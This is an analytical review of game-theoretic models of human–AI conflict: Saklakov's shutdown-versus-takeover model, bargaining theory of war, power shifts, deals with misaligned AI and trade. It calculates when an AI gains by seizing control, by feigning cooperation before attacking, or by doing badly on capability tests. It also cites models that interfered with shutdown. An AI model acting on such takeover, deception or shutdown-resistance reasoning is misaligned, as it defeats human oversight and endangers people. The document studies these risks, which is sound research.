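If the AI always waits, the human does best to allow the code only on the new version, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old-version code without asking and waits only when it has new-version code, because the pair then get the payoff of 3, which outweighs the occasional −1. So under the best plan, the AI sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human who shares its goals.

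In this example, the AI could solve the problem by telling the human which code it has. The human would then run only compatible code, for an average of 2, and the AI could always wait. In general, Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer if it can tell the human everything it has observed. But partial measures, such as giving the human more information or letting the two sides exchange a limited message, can lead the AI to defer less often.

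In all these games, the AI bypasses the human because it judges that this is better for the human. This is a serious problem if its judgement is poor, but their goals do not conflict. An AI that does not care what people want has no reason to learn from their decision to switch it off, so it would treat the human much like the lightning.

### Saklakov's confrontation model

In Saklakov's model, an AI receives a reward *r* in every step that it keeps running, and humans have a fixed chance *p* of shutting it down for good in each step. The AI can accept this risk or take over, which carries a one-time penalty *C* but means that nobody can shut it down afterward. It discounts future rewards by a factor *g* per step.

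If the AI cooperates, it receives *r* now. The next reward is worth *g*(1 − *p*)*r*, because the AI discounts it by *g* and survives to receive it with probability 1 − *p*. The one after that is worth *g*²(1 − *p*)²*r*, and the series adds up to *r*/(1 − *g*(1 − *p*)). If the AI takes over, it loses *C* and receives nothing in this step, but it receives *r* in every later step, for a discounted total of −*C* + *gr*/(1 − *g*).

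With *g* = 0.99, *p* = 0.01 and *r* = 1, cooperation is worth about 50.25 and takeover is worth 99 − *C*. Takeover is therefore worth more if its cost, *C*, is less than about 48.75 steps' worth of reward. Saklakov describes this AI as far-sighted and the risk of shutdown as modest, which is reasonable if a step lasts a year. But if a step lasts a day, the AI values a reward a year away at less than 3% of the same reward today, and has less than a 3% chance of avoiding shutdown for the year.

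A less patient AI may prefer to stay under human control. With *g* = 0.9 and the same 1% risk, cooperation is worth about 9.17 and a free takeover is worth 9. A free takeover is worth more than cooperation only if *p* is larger than ((1 − *g*)/*g*)². This threshold is about 1.2% per step when *g* is 0.9 but only 0.01% when *g* is 0.99.

### What if the takeover might fail?

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If an attempt can instead fail and leave the AI with nothing, the AI gains on average only when the chance of success is above some threshold. With *g* = 0.99, *p* = 0.01 and no other losses, success is worth 99 and cooperation about 50.25, so the threshold is about 51%. If an attempt also reduces the AI's payoff by 10 whether or not it succeeds, the threshold is about 61%.

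The required chance depends on how likely a shutdown is, as the following table shows for *g* = 0.99 and *r* = 1.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | A certain takeover pays if it costs less than | A free takeover pays if its success chance is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Never pays | Never pays |
| 0.1% | 91 | 8 | 92% |
| 1% | 50.25 | 48.75 | 51% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 89.8 | 9% |

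An AI that expects humans to shut it down soon has little to lose, so it would attempt a takeover even if it would probably fail. In this model, the AI can always act before humans do, so a higher chance of shutdown never protects them. In reality, being ready to shut the AI down might also help humans stop some takeover attempts. This would make people safer if it reduced the AI's chance of success enough to offset the AI's greater incentive to try.

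The possibility of failure also gives the AI a reason to wait. Saklakov argues that it should take over immediately or never, but acknowledges that this might not hold if the AI became more capable over time. Suppose an attempt has a 60% chance of success now and a 95% chance after 20 steps. With *g* = 0.99, *p* = 0.01 and no cost, attacking now is worth about 59. Cooperating for 20 steps and then attacking is worth about 80, after allowing for the risk of shutdown during those steps. An AI in this position would behave exactly like a cooperative one for 20 steps, so people could learn little about its incentives from its good behaviour.

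### Is fear of shutdown the only motive?

In Saklakov's model, the AI's only reason to seize control is to avoid being shut down. If *p* is zero, it never gains by taking over. Even if takeover carries no other penalty, the AI loses one step's reward and then earns the same *r* as before.

An AI that controlled the world's computers, factories and energy could probably pursue most goals faster than one that had to share them, so it is not very realistic to assume that takeover would leave its reward per step unchanged. Salib and Goldstein's game includes such a gain, because the winner gets the loser's resources. In Saklakov's model, if *g* is 0.99 and takeover carries no penalty, a rise of just over 1% in reward per step is enough for the AI to gain by seizing control, even with no risk of shutdown. If the penalty is 10 times the original reward per step, a rise of about 11% is enough.

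Takeover could also reduce the AI's reward, for example if people maintained its hardware. With *p* = 0.01, an AI that would lose half its reward per step without human help would not attempt a takeover even if it were certain to succeed and the attempt itself took away no reward. People could remove the AI's motive by promising never to switch it off if it would seize control only to avoid shutdown. If it wants resources, the same promise would leave the motive in place and give up people's main safeguard.

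For an aligned AI, Saklakov sets *C* so high that the AI can never gain by taking over. The theorem that an aligned AI never confronts humans is therefore true almost by definition, and the difficult part is building such an AI. *The shutdown problem* (2024) presents three theorems, which suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

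### Would most goals give an AI this motive?

Saklakov claims that almost any reward function would lead a misaligned AI to take over, except pathological ones that reward shutdown itself. He relies on a theorem from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). They study an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and always makes the best possible choices. They take a reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many shuffled versions make a given choice optimal. They say that "most" reward functions favour one choice over another if at least as many shuffles favour it as oppose it.

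The result about shutdown applies to an agent that cares only about its average reward in the very long run. Suppose there are several states where it could stay forever, one of which is shutdown, and no two have the same reward. The agent does best to end up in the state with the highest reward. If the rewards are shuffled among three such states, shutdown has the highest reward in one third of the shuffles. With 1,000 states, it does in one shuffle in 1,000. Under most reward functions, the agent therefore does best to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is only one of the states where it could stay.

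But in Saklakov's model, the AI can end up in only two states, shut down or in control, because a fixed risk of shutdown prevents it from staying under human control forever. Half of the shuffles favour each state, so the theorem doesn't show that most favour takeover. Turner and colleagues state that a strict majority requires at least three possible end states.

Saklakov could reply that being in control stands for a huge number of possible futures, which would restore the majority. But shutdown could also leave the world in many conditions, and an AI might care which one. If 10 of 100 possible end states follow a shutdown, shutdown is optimal in 10% of the shuffles, which is not negligible. The result therefore depends on how the modeller divides up the possible futures.

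Saklakov also says that Turner and colleagues proved that an optimal agent "almost surely" avoids shutdown, but they proved this only for a majority of shuffles. A footnote credits Hadfield-Menell and colleagues with the same result, but their theorems are about a robot that is unsure of the value of one action. Saklakov's own formulas also contradict the claim, since an AI with *g* = 0.9 that faces a 1% risk of shutdown prefers to cooperate even though it wants to keep running.

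Even if power-seeking is optimal for a large majority of shuffles, that share is not the probability that a real AI will seek power. Turner and colleagues point out that designers do not choose reward functions at random, and that the theorem covers optimal agents, but trained systems are rarely optimal. They also say that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) adds that such theorems rely on fairly specific assumptions about an agent's final goals, such as that it maximises a discounted sum of rewards. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reviews several of these theorems and argues that none is strong enough to support the case for existential risk.

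These objections do not refute the weaker claim that, for many goals, an AI can achieve more if it keeps running. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* mentions tests in which some language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism when they had unfinished tasks. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends a version of the argument that does not rely on counting goals, but accepts that knowing the direction of an incentive is not enough to predict behavior without also knowing its size.

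### Does an incentive to take over rule out peace?

Saklakov next lets the humans choose whether to trust the AI or try to shut it down first, while the AI can cooperate or fight. The AI's "confrontation incentive" is the value of takeover minus the value of cooperation. Saklakov's central theorem is that peace cannot be stable if this incentive is zero or more. If it is negative, peace can be an equilibrium.

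The theorem fails when the incentive is exactly zero. The AI then gains nothing by switching from cooperation to fighting, and the humans prefer to trust it if it cooperates, so peace is still a Nash equilibrium.

A larger problem is that Saklakov holds *p* fixed when calculating the incentive, even though humans choose *p*. With *p* at 1%, even an AI that humans have decided to trust expects them to shut it down eventually. If trusting the AI means never shutting it down, *p* is zero and the incentive is always negative. The AI then cooperates, and the humans have no reason to stop trusting it, because their payoff in Saklakov's model is highest when the AI cooperates and they leave it running.

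If the AI expects humans to shut it down after the current step, cooperation is worth only 1 to it. With *g* = 0.99, it then does better to fight if the losses from takeover are less than 98. Humans who expect it to fight do better to strike first. So the same AI can end up in stable peace or in war, depending on what each side expects, which makes the game a stag hunt. Saklakov introduces it as an assurance game and mentions that the AI's incentive to fight could rise if it expected an attack, but the theorem leaves this out. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* notes that models of shutdown commonly take its probability as an input.

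War is not certain even if *p* is fixed and the incentive is positive. Saklakov gives the AI a payoff of 0 if it cooperates while humans shut it down, and an unspecified "low" payoff if both sides fight. If "low" is less than 0, the AI would rather accept a shutdown than resist one already under way. But if the AI won't resist, humans would rather trust it, and if they trust it, the AI would rather fight. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so in equilibrium each side chooses at random, and sometimes neither attacks.

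Letting humans choose *p* makes peace possible in the model, but only if the AI expects shutdown to be very unlikely. With *g* = 0.99 and a takeover cost of 10, it cooperates only if it expects the chance of shutdown to stay below about 0.12% per step. If the takeover cost is zero, the limit is about 0.01%. People who keep an off switch for emergencies would find it hard to make a promise to stay below these limits believable, since the purpose of the switch is to let them change their minds. They would also risk being harmed by a misaligned AI while it was still cooperating, which the model ignores.

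## Why would humans and AI fight if a settlement costs both less?

The games in the last two sections let each side attack or hold back, but not bargain over terms. In the bargaining model of war, humans and AI would usually both do better by dividing what they want than by fighting over it. They would fight only if they could not find a division that both preferred to fighting, or could not trust each other to keep to it. Goldstein argues that both problems are especially likely between humans and AI. The model gives more support to the second. A weak AI that is likely to become much stronger cannot credibly promise to keep accepting a weak party's share, so humans may prefer to fight while they can still win.

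### The settlements that both sides prefer to war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when they know war will be costly. Both sides could do better by agreeing to an outcome similar to the one they expect from fighting and avoiding the costs.

Suppose humans and an AI want the same resources, worth 1 in total, and the winner of a war takes everything. Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning, and let *cA* and *cH* be the costs of war to the AI and to humans, as fractions of the resources' total value. On average, war is worth *p* − *cA* to the AI and 1 − *p* − *cH* to humans. The AI would rather settle than fight if it gets more than *p* − *cA*, and humans would rather settle if the AI gets less than *p* + *cH*.

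If the AI would win with probability 0.3 and war would destroy 0.1 of the value for each side, both prefer any settlement that gives the AI a share between 0.2 and 0.4 to war. At a share of 0.3, the AI gets 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it expects from war, and humans get 0.7 instead of 0.6. This range is as wide as the total value war would destroy, however strong the AI is. An AI that would win with probability 0.8 would demand more, but both sides would still accept any share from 0.7 to 0.9.

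Goldstein uses a version in which war destroys a fixed fraction of the resources. If war destroys a fifth of them and the AI has a 70% chance of winning, the AI needs at least 56% of the original resources to settle, and humans would concede up to 76%. The formula in the manuscript version of the paper wrongly gives an upper limit of 24%, which would mean that no deal exists, but this error does not affect the rest of the argument.

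Fearon's result assumes that the sides do not enjoy gambling and that they can divide the prize. Some disputes with an AI, such as whether to delete it, look indivisible. However, *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) points out that the sides could still hold a lottery. A lottery that spared the AI with probability 0.3 would give each side the same odds as the war, without the destruction. But the loser would have no reason to respect the result.

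The model also assumes that keeping the peace costs nothing. Powell notes that states may prefer war if deterring an attack forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. In the first example, the range of acceptable settlements disappears if guarding against each other costs the two sides more than 0.2 in total. These costs could matter if people had to monitor every powerful AI system indefinitely.

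### Disagreement about who would win

If both sides are too optimistic, there may be no deal that both would accept. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 60% chance of winning and humans think it has 30%. If war would cost each side 0.1, the AI will not accept less than 0.5 and humans will not give up more than 0.4. No deal exists because the gap between the estimates, 0.3, is larger than the total cost of war, 0.2. Disagreement makes a deal easier when both sides are pessimistic. If the AI thought it had a 30% chance and humans thought it had 60%, both would accept any share for the AI from 0.2 to 0.7.

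Goldstein gives many reasons why an AI's chance of winning would be hard to estimate. Test scores do not translate into odds of victory, nobody has fought such a war, biological weapons might be useless against software, and AI systems can behave unpredictably in new situations. But two sides can be equally unsure and still make the same estimate. If both put the AI's chance at 30%, their uncertainty does not change the range of settlements they both prefer to war, and if they dislike risk, it widens that range.

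Goldstein accepts this and adds reasons why the estimates might differ. AI systems may analyse evidence differently from people, either side may bluff, and people may assume that an AI could never be more than a docile tool. The first and last reasons are hard to reconcile with Goldstein's assumption that both sides act more or less rationally. Under Fearon's strict definition, rational sides with the same information reach the same estimate, so only private information can make them disagree. But Fearon suspects that the limits of human reasoning may explain disagreements about strength better than private information does. He knew of no clear case in which leaders lowered their estimate of their own chances because an opponent refused to back down. Goldstein's argument may therefore be stronger without the assumption of rationality.

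Where the disagreement does come from private information, the sides may still not share it, because revealing an advantage can weaken it. Fearon gives the example of the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence, but explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. An AI that had found a flaw in a military network would have the same problem, because people would repair the flaw as soon as the AI proved it existed.

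Private information can lead to war even if both sides reason perfectly. Suppose the AI knows whether it is weak, with a 30% chance of winning, or strong, with a 60% chance, but humans do not. Humans can offer it a share of 0.2, which only a weak AI would accept, or 0.5, which either would accept. Offering 0.5 leaves humans with 0.5. Offering 0.2 leaves them with 0.8 if the AI is weak, and with an average of 0.3 after a war if it is strong. The lower offer is better on average if humans think the AI is less than 60% likely to be strong. If they put that chance at 40%, their best choice carries a 40% risk of war.

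Asking the AI would not help, because a weak AI would also claim to be strong. Baliga and Sjöström report that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the private information is about military strength. In this example, that is true if humans think the chance of a strong AI is below one third, because any procedure that always avoided war would have to give both kinds of AI at least 0.5, and humans would do better on average by fighting. Even then, war is only a possibility. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

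### When AI is getting stronger

A coming shift in power can cause war even if both sides agree on the odds. Let *p1* be the AI's chance of winning now, *p2* its chance later, and *d* the discount factor. If all present and future resources are worth 1, this period's resources are worth 1 − *d* and all later resources are worth *d*.

If humans fight now, they expect 1 − *p1* − *cH*. If they wait, the most the AI can offer them is everything in the present period, worth 1 − *d*. Later, the AI could get *p2* − *cA* by fighting and won't accept less, which leaves humans with at most *d*(1 − *p2* + *cA*). Peace is therefore worth at most 1 − *d*(*p2* − *cA*) to them, and they do better by fighting now if

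*d* × *p2* − *p1* > *cH* + *d* × *cA*.

This is a two-period version of a condition from Powell, who shows that bargaining fails when power shifts in one period by more than the sides would save by avoiding war. The table below uses a present chance of 10%, a discount factor of 0.95 and costs of 0.2 for each side.

| AI's later chance of winning | Humans' payoff from fighting now | Most that humans can get from peace | Result |
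|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.715 | Peace is possible |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.43 | War |

The AI does not want this war, which is worth −0.1 to it. It would promise to take only a small share forever, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon explains that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect the other side to attack.

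The peaceful result at 50% depends on the generous assumption that humans will keep everything the two sides save by avoiding the later war. In Fearon's version, the rising side, here the AI, makes the demands and takes those savings. The AI then gets *p2* + *cH* later instead of *p2* − *cA*, and humans attack now if *d* × *p2* − *p1* is greater than (1 − *d*) × *cH*. With the same numbers, the threshold changes as follows.

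| Who keeps the savings from avoiding a later war | Humans attack now if the AI's later chance will be above |
|---|---|
| Humans | 52% |
| Both sides equally | 32% |
| The AI | 12% |

An AI gaining strength would probably gain bargaining power too, so the lower thresholds seem more realistic. If the AI could dictate terms later, a rise from 10% to 12% would be enough to cause war.

Goldstein expects large shifts in power because more computing power and data make AI more capable, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI systems may help improve their successors. He considers sudden jumps especially dangerous, citing later work by Fearon on how gradual shifts can let rational sides avoid war. But that work, as Powell describes it, is about power that comes from the things the sides are bargaining over, such as territory. The sides can hand over land in small pieces, but they may have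 much less control over how an AI's abilities grow.

Gradual growth in the AI's power can still lead to war if it happens within a few years. Suppose the AI's chance of winning rises smoothly from 10% to 80% and the discount factor is 0.95 per year. If the AI could get 0.6 by fighting in *k* years, peace must be worth at least 0.95^*k* × 0.6 to it today. Humans do better by fighting now if that value is more than 0.3, which is true if the rise takes 13 years or less. This calculation again assumes that humans keep all the savings from avoiding a later war.

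Some bargains would themselves shift power between humans and AI. Goldstein's examples are an AI's right to improve itself and humans' right to keep an off switch. He sees no obvious compromise on the first, because even a limited right to self-improvement would make the AI somewhat stronger. In Fearon's analysis, however, a series of small concessions can keep the peace unless even the smallest possible concession causes a large jump in power. People could, for example, allow self-improvement in stages, or keep off switches for only some copies of an AI. The staged approach would fail if one stage made the AI suddenly much more capable.

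An advantage to striking first creates another commitment problem. Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.45 if it attacked first and 0.15 if humans did. If war costs each side 0.1, the AI will hold back only if its share of a settlement is at least 0.35, and humans will hold back only if the AI's share is at most 0.25. Both would prefer a settlement giving the AI 0.3 to a war that either side was equally likely to start, but each would gain still more by launching a surprise attack.

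Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an example of preventive war, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies the same logic to states racing to build advanced AI. However, Fearon doubts that Germany's fear of Russia's growth was enough by itself to cause war in 1914. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon thinks their fear made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

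### Agreeing on limits to a war

Goldstein's third cause, missing focal points, is about how far a war would spread. A focal point is an obvious stopping place that each side expects the other to respect, even if they have never discussed it. Thomas Schelling's examples include coastlines and the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons.

Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt. Each side gets 0.4 if both keep the war limited and 0.1 if both fight a total war. A side that escalates alone gets 0.3, and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back too. A side that thinks the other is equally likely to hold back or escalate would be indifferent, so even a weak convention could settle its choice.

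Many familiar conventions of war depend on both sides having similar things to lose. A state may spare enemy cities so that the enemy spares its own. An AI might have no cities or civilians, and any of its copies might be able to fight. Its data centres may be inside human cities, so people could not attack them without killing other people. Distance often protects human states from each other, but it might do little to hinder software.

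Fearon thinks two sides in a stag hunt should usually be able to solve the problem by talking. Humans and AI could also talk, and an AI would have things to protect, such as electricity supplies or stored copies of itself. They might agree, for instance, not to erase stored copies or attack hospitals. But each side would need to be able to tell when the other had broken the agreement, which could be difficult if an AI could copy itself in secret.

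It is also unclear whether a lack of focal points would make war more likely to begin. It might make wars rarer but more destructive, because two sides that expect a total war expect higher costs, and higher costs widen the range of possible deals. In the first example, raising each side's cost from 0.1 to 0.2 widens the range from 0.2–0.4 to 0.1–0.5. In the power-shift example, raising each side's cost from 0.2 to 0.3 raises the most generous threshold from 52% to about 72%.

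That conclusion depends on how the sides bargain. In a model by Baliga and Sjöström, each side can try to seize an advantage, hoping the other will accept it rather than fight. When war would be more harmful, the victim concedes more, so more players take that risk and war becomes more likely. A small clash over shutting down one system could also grow into a general war if neither side knew where the other would stop.

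### Would the proposed remedies work?

Goldstein suggests reducing disagreement through better tests of AI capabilities, research into how AI systems work internally, wargames, and AI systems that analyse evidence as people do. If these measures changed the estimates from 60% and 30% to 45% and 35%, the gap would fall below the total cost of war, and both sides would accept any human share from 0.35 to 0.45. Humans would get less than they first expected, but they would avoid a war they had been too optimistic about winning.

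More accurate measurement could also hasten a preventive attack. In the table of power shifts, humans who expect the AI's chance to reach 50% can keep the peace. If a new test convinces them that it will reach 80%, they do better by attacking while it is still 10%. Powell describes a similar case in the 1930s, when Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims. Measurement could also show that a feared shift was not coming. But an AI that expected a high score to provoke an attack would have a reason to do badly on the tests, and the problem of private information would return.

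Goldstein also recommends limiting the growth of AI capabilities, which deals with power shifts more directly. He mentions slower growth and a ban on AI systems improving other AI systems. In the example of gradual growth, war is certain unless the rise to 80% takes at least 14 years. Stopping the rise at 50% removes that certainty at any speed, provided that humans keep the savings from avoiding a later war. If the two sides would share those savings equally, the rise would have to stop at about 32%.

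The AI might also prefer a cap, because an immediate war is worth −0.1 to it, while a peaceful future with its chance capped at 50% is worth at least 0.285. Fearon notes that a rising state can have a reason to limit its own strength, because this may stop others from attacking it. But the cap would have to survive competition between companies and governments, and people would need good measurements to check it. Measurement is therefore safer with a cap than without one.

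To create focal points, Goldstein suggests separating civilian from military AI systems, giving AI systems bodies, or publishing a "price list" that matches each human city with a group of AI computers. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. The border would be visible to both sides and the AI would have something to lose, but the territory could also strengthen the AI by providing energy, computers and a place that people could not easily inspect. Baliga and Sjöström call this problem Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid off Danish invaders and made them a bigger threat.

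Other proposals would make peace more valuable or promises more believable. Trade, supported by the contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, would give both sides more to lose from war, which would widen the range of deals they prefer to fighting. Goldstein also recommends including AI systems in democracies, arguing that democracies almost never fight one another. In the bargaining model, this would reduce the risk of war only if democratic institutions revealed each side's strength or made promises easier to enforce. They might not if an AI could create voters by copying itself.

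### Who would do the bargaining?

Like the two-player games, the model treats all AI systems as one party. Goldstein replies that AI systems could learn to act together in stages, beginning with strikes and shared funds and later creating police forces and taxes. They might also fight without a government, as rebels do in civil wars. Divided AI systems could therefore be dangerous, but they might not be able to keep a settlement. If no one can control every AI system, there is no way to promise that all of them will respect the terms.

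Another of Goldstein's remedies is to build AI systems with very different designs, so that they would find it hard to join forces against people. That would reduce their chance of winning, but it could also leave humans with no one to negotiate with. Humans are divided too. Powell describes how factions within a state can cause a war that would not occur if the state acted as one, because the factions cannot commit to sharing the benefits of peace.

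Like Salib and Goldstein's game, Goldstein's paper leaves out AI that is far stronger than humanity. Goldstein's reason is that fighting would cost such an AI almost nothing. The formula still gives an answer for this case. If the AI has a 99% chance of winning and war would cost it 0.001, it will demand at least 0.989 of the resources. The two sides can then avoid war only if humans accept about 1% or less, which is the kind of stable but poor bargain that Mohseni describes.

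The exclusion also cannot remove much stronger AI from the argument about power shifts, because humans may attack a human-level AI now if they expect it to become much stronger later.

### Could humans and AI make credible deals?

Some researchers propose making deals with misaligned AI systems while the systems are still too weak to take over. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) describes AI systems promising to be safe and useful for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. People would pay the systems later, after verifying that the systems had kept the promise and would spend the payment acceptably. *Making deals with early schemers* (Redwood Research, 2025) suggests paying early misaligned systems to help prevent takeover attempts by more dangerous later ones.

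These deals could avoid part of the power-shift problem, because the AI making the promise is not the one that will become stronger. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that an early AI cannot be confident that its successors will share its goals, so both it and humans have reason to stop those successors from taking over. An AI that expected its successors to share its goals would have much less reason to accept a deal.

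The AI would also have to believe that humans would keep their promise. If it gets nothing when they break it, an AI that could get 0.2 by fighting needs a promise of at least 0.4 when it is only 50% confident that they will keep it. Humans in the first example would not offer more than 0.4, so if the AI were any less confident, there would be no deal. A weaker AI needs less confidence. If it could get only 0.02 by fighting and humans would offer 0.1, 20% is enough. Redwood Research likewise expects to have to offer more generous terms to compensate an AI for the risk that humans will break their promise.

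Even that much confidence could be hard to achieve. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that people have a great deal of control over AI systems, so the systems can't easily judge whether an offer is genuine. An AI that had seen many fake offers in tests would have good reason to doubt a real one.

People also could not quickly verify an AI's promise never to attempt a takeover, so *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours exchanges that both sides can complete and check soon. For example, people might pay an AI to point out where its copies had secretly sabotaged safety research. However, a comment on *Making deals with early schemers* warns that an AI might be unable to prove to sceptics that it was misaligned.

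Another obstacle is that an AI company can offer money or computing time but has no authority to commit future governments to sharing resources with an AI. The *taxonomy* also warns that the opportunity for a deal could be brief if AI improves quickly. One generation of systems might be so easy to control that people don't need a deal, and the next might be too powerful to accept anything a company could offer.

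## How do relative strength and trade change the predicted outcome?

A stronger side has more to gain from fighting, but both sides would lose the benefits of trade. Which effect is larger depends on how much extra resources improve a side's chance of winning, and on whether human work stays worth more to an AI than the resources people live on. The earlier games took the chance of victory and the value of peace as given. Other models derive them from each side's resources, arms and production.

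### How resources become a chance of winning

A contest success function is a formula for each side's chance of winning a fight, given the resources both sides commit. In the ratio form, often called the Tullock form after the economist Gordon Tullock, an AI with resources *A* fighting humans with resources *H* wins with probability *A*^*k*/(*A*^*k* + *H*^*k*). A larger *k* gives the side with more resources a higher chance of winning.

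| AI's resources compared with humans' | AI's chance at *k* = 1 | At *k* = 2 | At *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 33% | 20% | 6% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Double | 67% | 80% | 94% |

Whether a model predicts a preventive war can depend on *k*. Suppose that, in the two-period bargaining model, the AI's resources will grow from half as large as humans' to twice as large, the discount factor is 0.95, and war costs each side 0.2. If *k* is 1, peace is possible provided that humans keep the savings from avoiding a later war, but if *k* is 4, humans attack immediately.

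Nobody has measured *k* for a conflict between humans and AI. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya show that economists can derive the ratio form in four ways, including from axioms and from chance events in the contest. These derivations are a reason to take the formula seriously, but estimating *k* would require data from actual fights.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that success may depend on the difference between the two sides' commitments instead of their ratio. If a fight of 1 unit against 2 becomes a fight of 101 against 102, the weaker side's chance rises from 33% to almost 50% in the ratio form with *k* = 1, but does not change in the difference form. Mutual disarmament is never an equilibrium in the ratio form, because a tiny force wins everything against an opponent with none, but it can last in the difference form, where a tiny force barely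 changes the odds.

### Producing or arming

A side cannot use the resources it spends on weapons to produce anything else. In a simple model of this choice, humans have 200 units of resources and an AI has 100. Each side divides its units between production and weapons, and the winner takes everything both sides produced. The fight destroys nothing, and *k* is 1.

In equilibrium, each side puts 75 units into arms. Together they produce 150, and each has an even chance of winning it, so each expects 75. If the AI moved one more unit into arms, its chance of winning would rise to 50.3%, but output would fall to 149 and its expected payoff would drop slightly. The same is true for humans.

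The AI, as the weaker side, spends 75% of its resources on arms, while humans spend 37.5%. The AI spends a larger share because most of the prize comes from human production, and it gives up little of its own output to compete for it. Without arms, humans would have kept 200 and the AI 100. Humans lose 125 from the arms race and the AI loses 25, so humans, as the stronger side, have more reason to want an agreement.

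If *k* is 4, the AI puts all 100 of its units into arms and humans put in about 117. Output falls to about 83, and the AI wins 35% of the time, compared with the 6% predicted from total resources. So an estimate of the odds based only on what each side owns could be badly wrong.

These results assume that the AI can arm as freely as people can, which is doubtful while people own its hardware. They also assume that a unit of arms is equally effective on both sides. If the AI's arms were four times as effective and *k* were 1, the AI would spend 50 units on arms to humans' 100 and still win two-thirds of the time.

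Another assumption is that the prize grows with what the sides produce. Hausken's *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* compares models that assume this with models in which the prize is fixed. A new agent increases the total in a production model, but only adds competition for it in a fixed-prize model. Production models fit an AI that mainly creates new wealth, while fixed-prize models fit one that mainly competes for existing land and energy.

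### What humans could still sell

Repeated trade can prevent conflict only while people have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein expect humans to stay better than AI at some tasks for a while, perhaps because training data is scarce or because delicate work suits human hands. They think this advantage will probably disappear eventually, and their argument for trade after that relies on comparative advantage.

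The following example has two tasks, research and repairing computers. The AI is better at both.

| | Research per hour | Repairs per hour | Research given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI (one hour of computing time)** | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| **Human (one hour of work)** | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI has 100 hours of computing time a day and needs 100 repairs. If it does the repairs itself, it spends 10 hours on them and produces 9,000 units of research in the other 90. If people do the repairs, they work for 50 hours and the AI produces 10,000 units. Any price between 0.5 and 10 units of research per repair benefits both sides. At a price of 4, the AI pays 400 and keeps 9,600, while people get 400 instead of the 50 they could have produced in the same time.

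Salib and Goldstein argue that trade can become more valuable as AI improves, because the AI gives up more output for every hour it spends on minor tasks. This is true in the example if the AI improves only at research. If it could produce 1,000 units of research an hour, it would trade up to 100 of them for a repair. But if it improved only at repairs, to 100 an hour, it would trade at most 1 unit for a repair. At 200 repairs an hour, it would give up the same amount of research per repair as people do, and neither side would gain from trade. Above 200, humans would have a comparative advantage in research, but they would have only one unit an hour to sell.

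### Copies, wages and seizure

The example depends on computing time being scarce. An AI can copy itself, so it does not have to choose between research and repairs if it can get more hardware. If another hour of computing time cost it the equivalent of 5 units of research, it could use that hour to do 10 repairs at 0.5 units each. People could then charge no more than 0.5 for a repair, which would leave them no better off than doing research. Growiec and Prettner (2025) make a similar argument about the whole economy in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Computing power can grow without limit relative to the number of people, and once machines can do all essential work, people keep jobs only while they cost less than machines. Growiec and Prettner expect people to lose that competition eventually.

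Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI's time is not limited if it can copy itself, but reply that the copies still need chips and electricity. An AI short of specialised chips could hire people for other work, since people do not need those chips to live.

Comparative advantage implies that people and AIs can gain from trade, but not that people will earn enough to live on. If people can earn at most 1 unit of research per hour of work, and the AI could produce 3 units with the food, land and energy needed to support that hour of work, people cannot outbid the AI for what they need. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They answer that a very capable AI might remove the shortage, for example by building fusion reactors, and then be short only of chips. But making and running more chips also takes energy,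 so an AI could be short of both.

People might instead live on income from property, as long as the AI respected their ownership. Comparative advantage explains why trading is better than having no contact, but the AI could also take what people own. Trade at a price of 4 gives it 9,600 units a day. If it seized enough human resources for another 20 hours of computing time, it could do its own repairs and still produce 11,000. The next table shows the smallest gain in computing time that would make an attack worthwhile, assuming that the outcome is permanent, that a failed attack leaves the AI with nothing and that the war causes it no other losses.

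| AI's chance of winning | Extra computing time needed per day |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 6 hours |
| 90% | More than 17 hours |
| 50% | More than 102 hours |

In this example, trade protects people well when the AI might lose. An AI with even odds of winning would attack only if victory would more than double its computing time, while an AI that is sure to win would attack for a gain of just over 6%. Salib and Goldstein reply that only an extremely powerful AI could ignore the risk of defeat, the cost of weapons and the destruction of the things it wanted. People could add other deterrents, such as a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips after an attack, but this would work only if the AI could not disable the system first.

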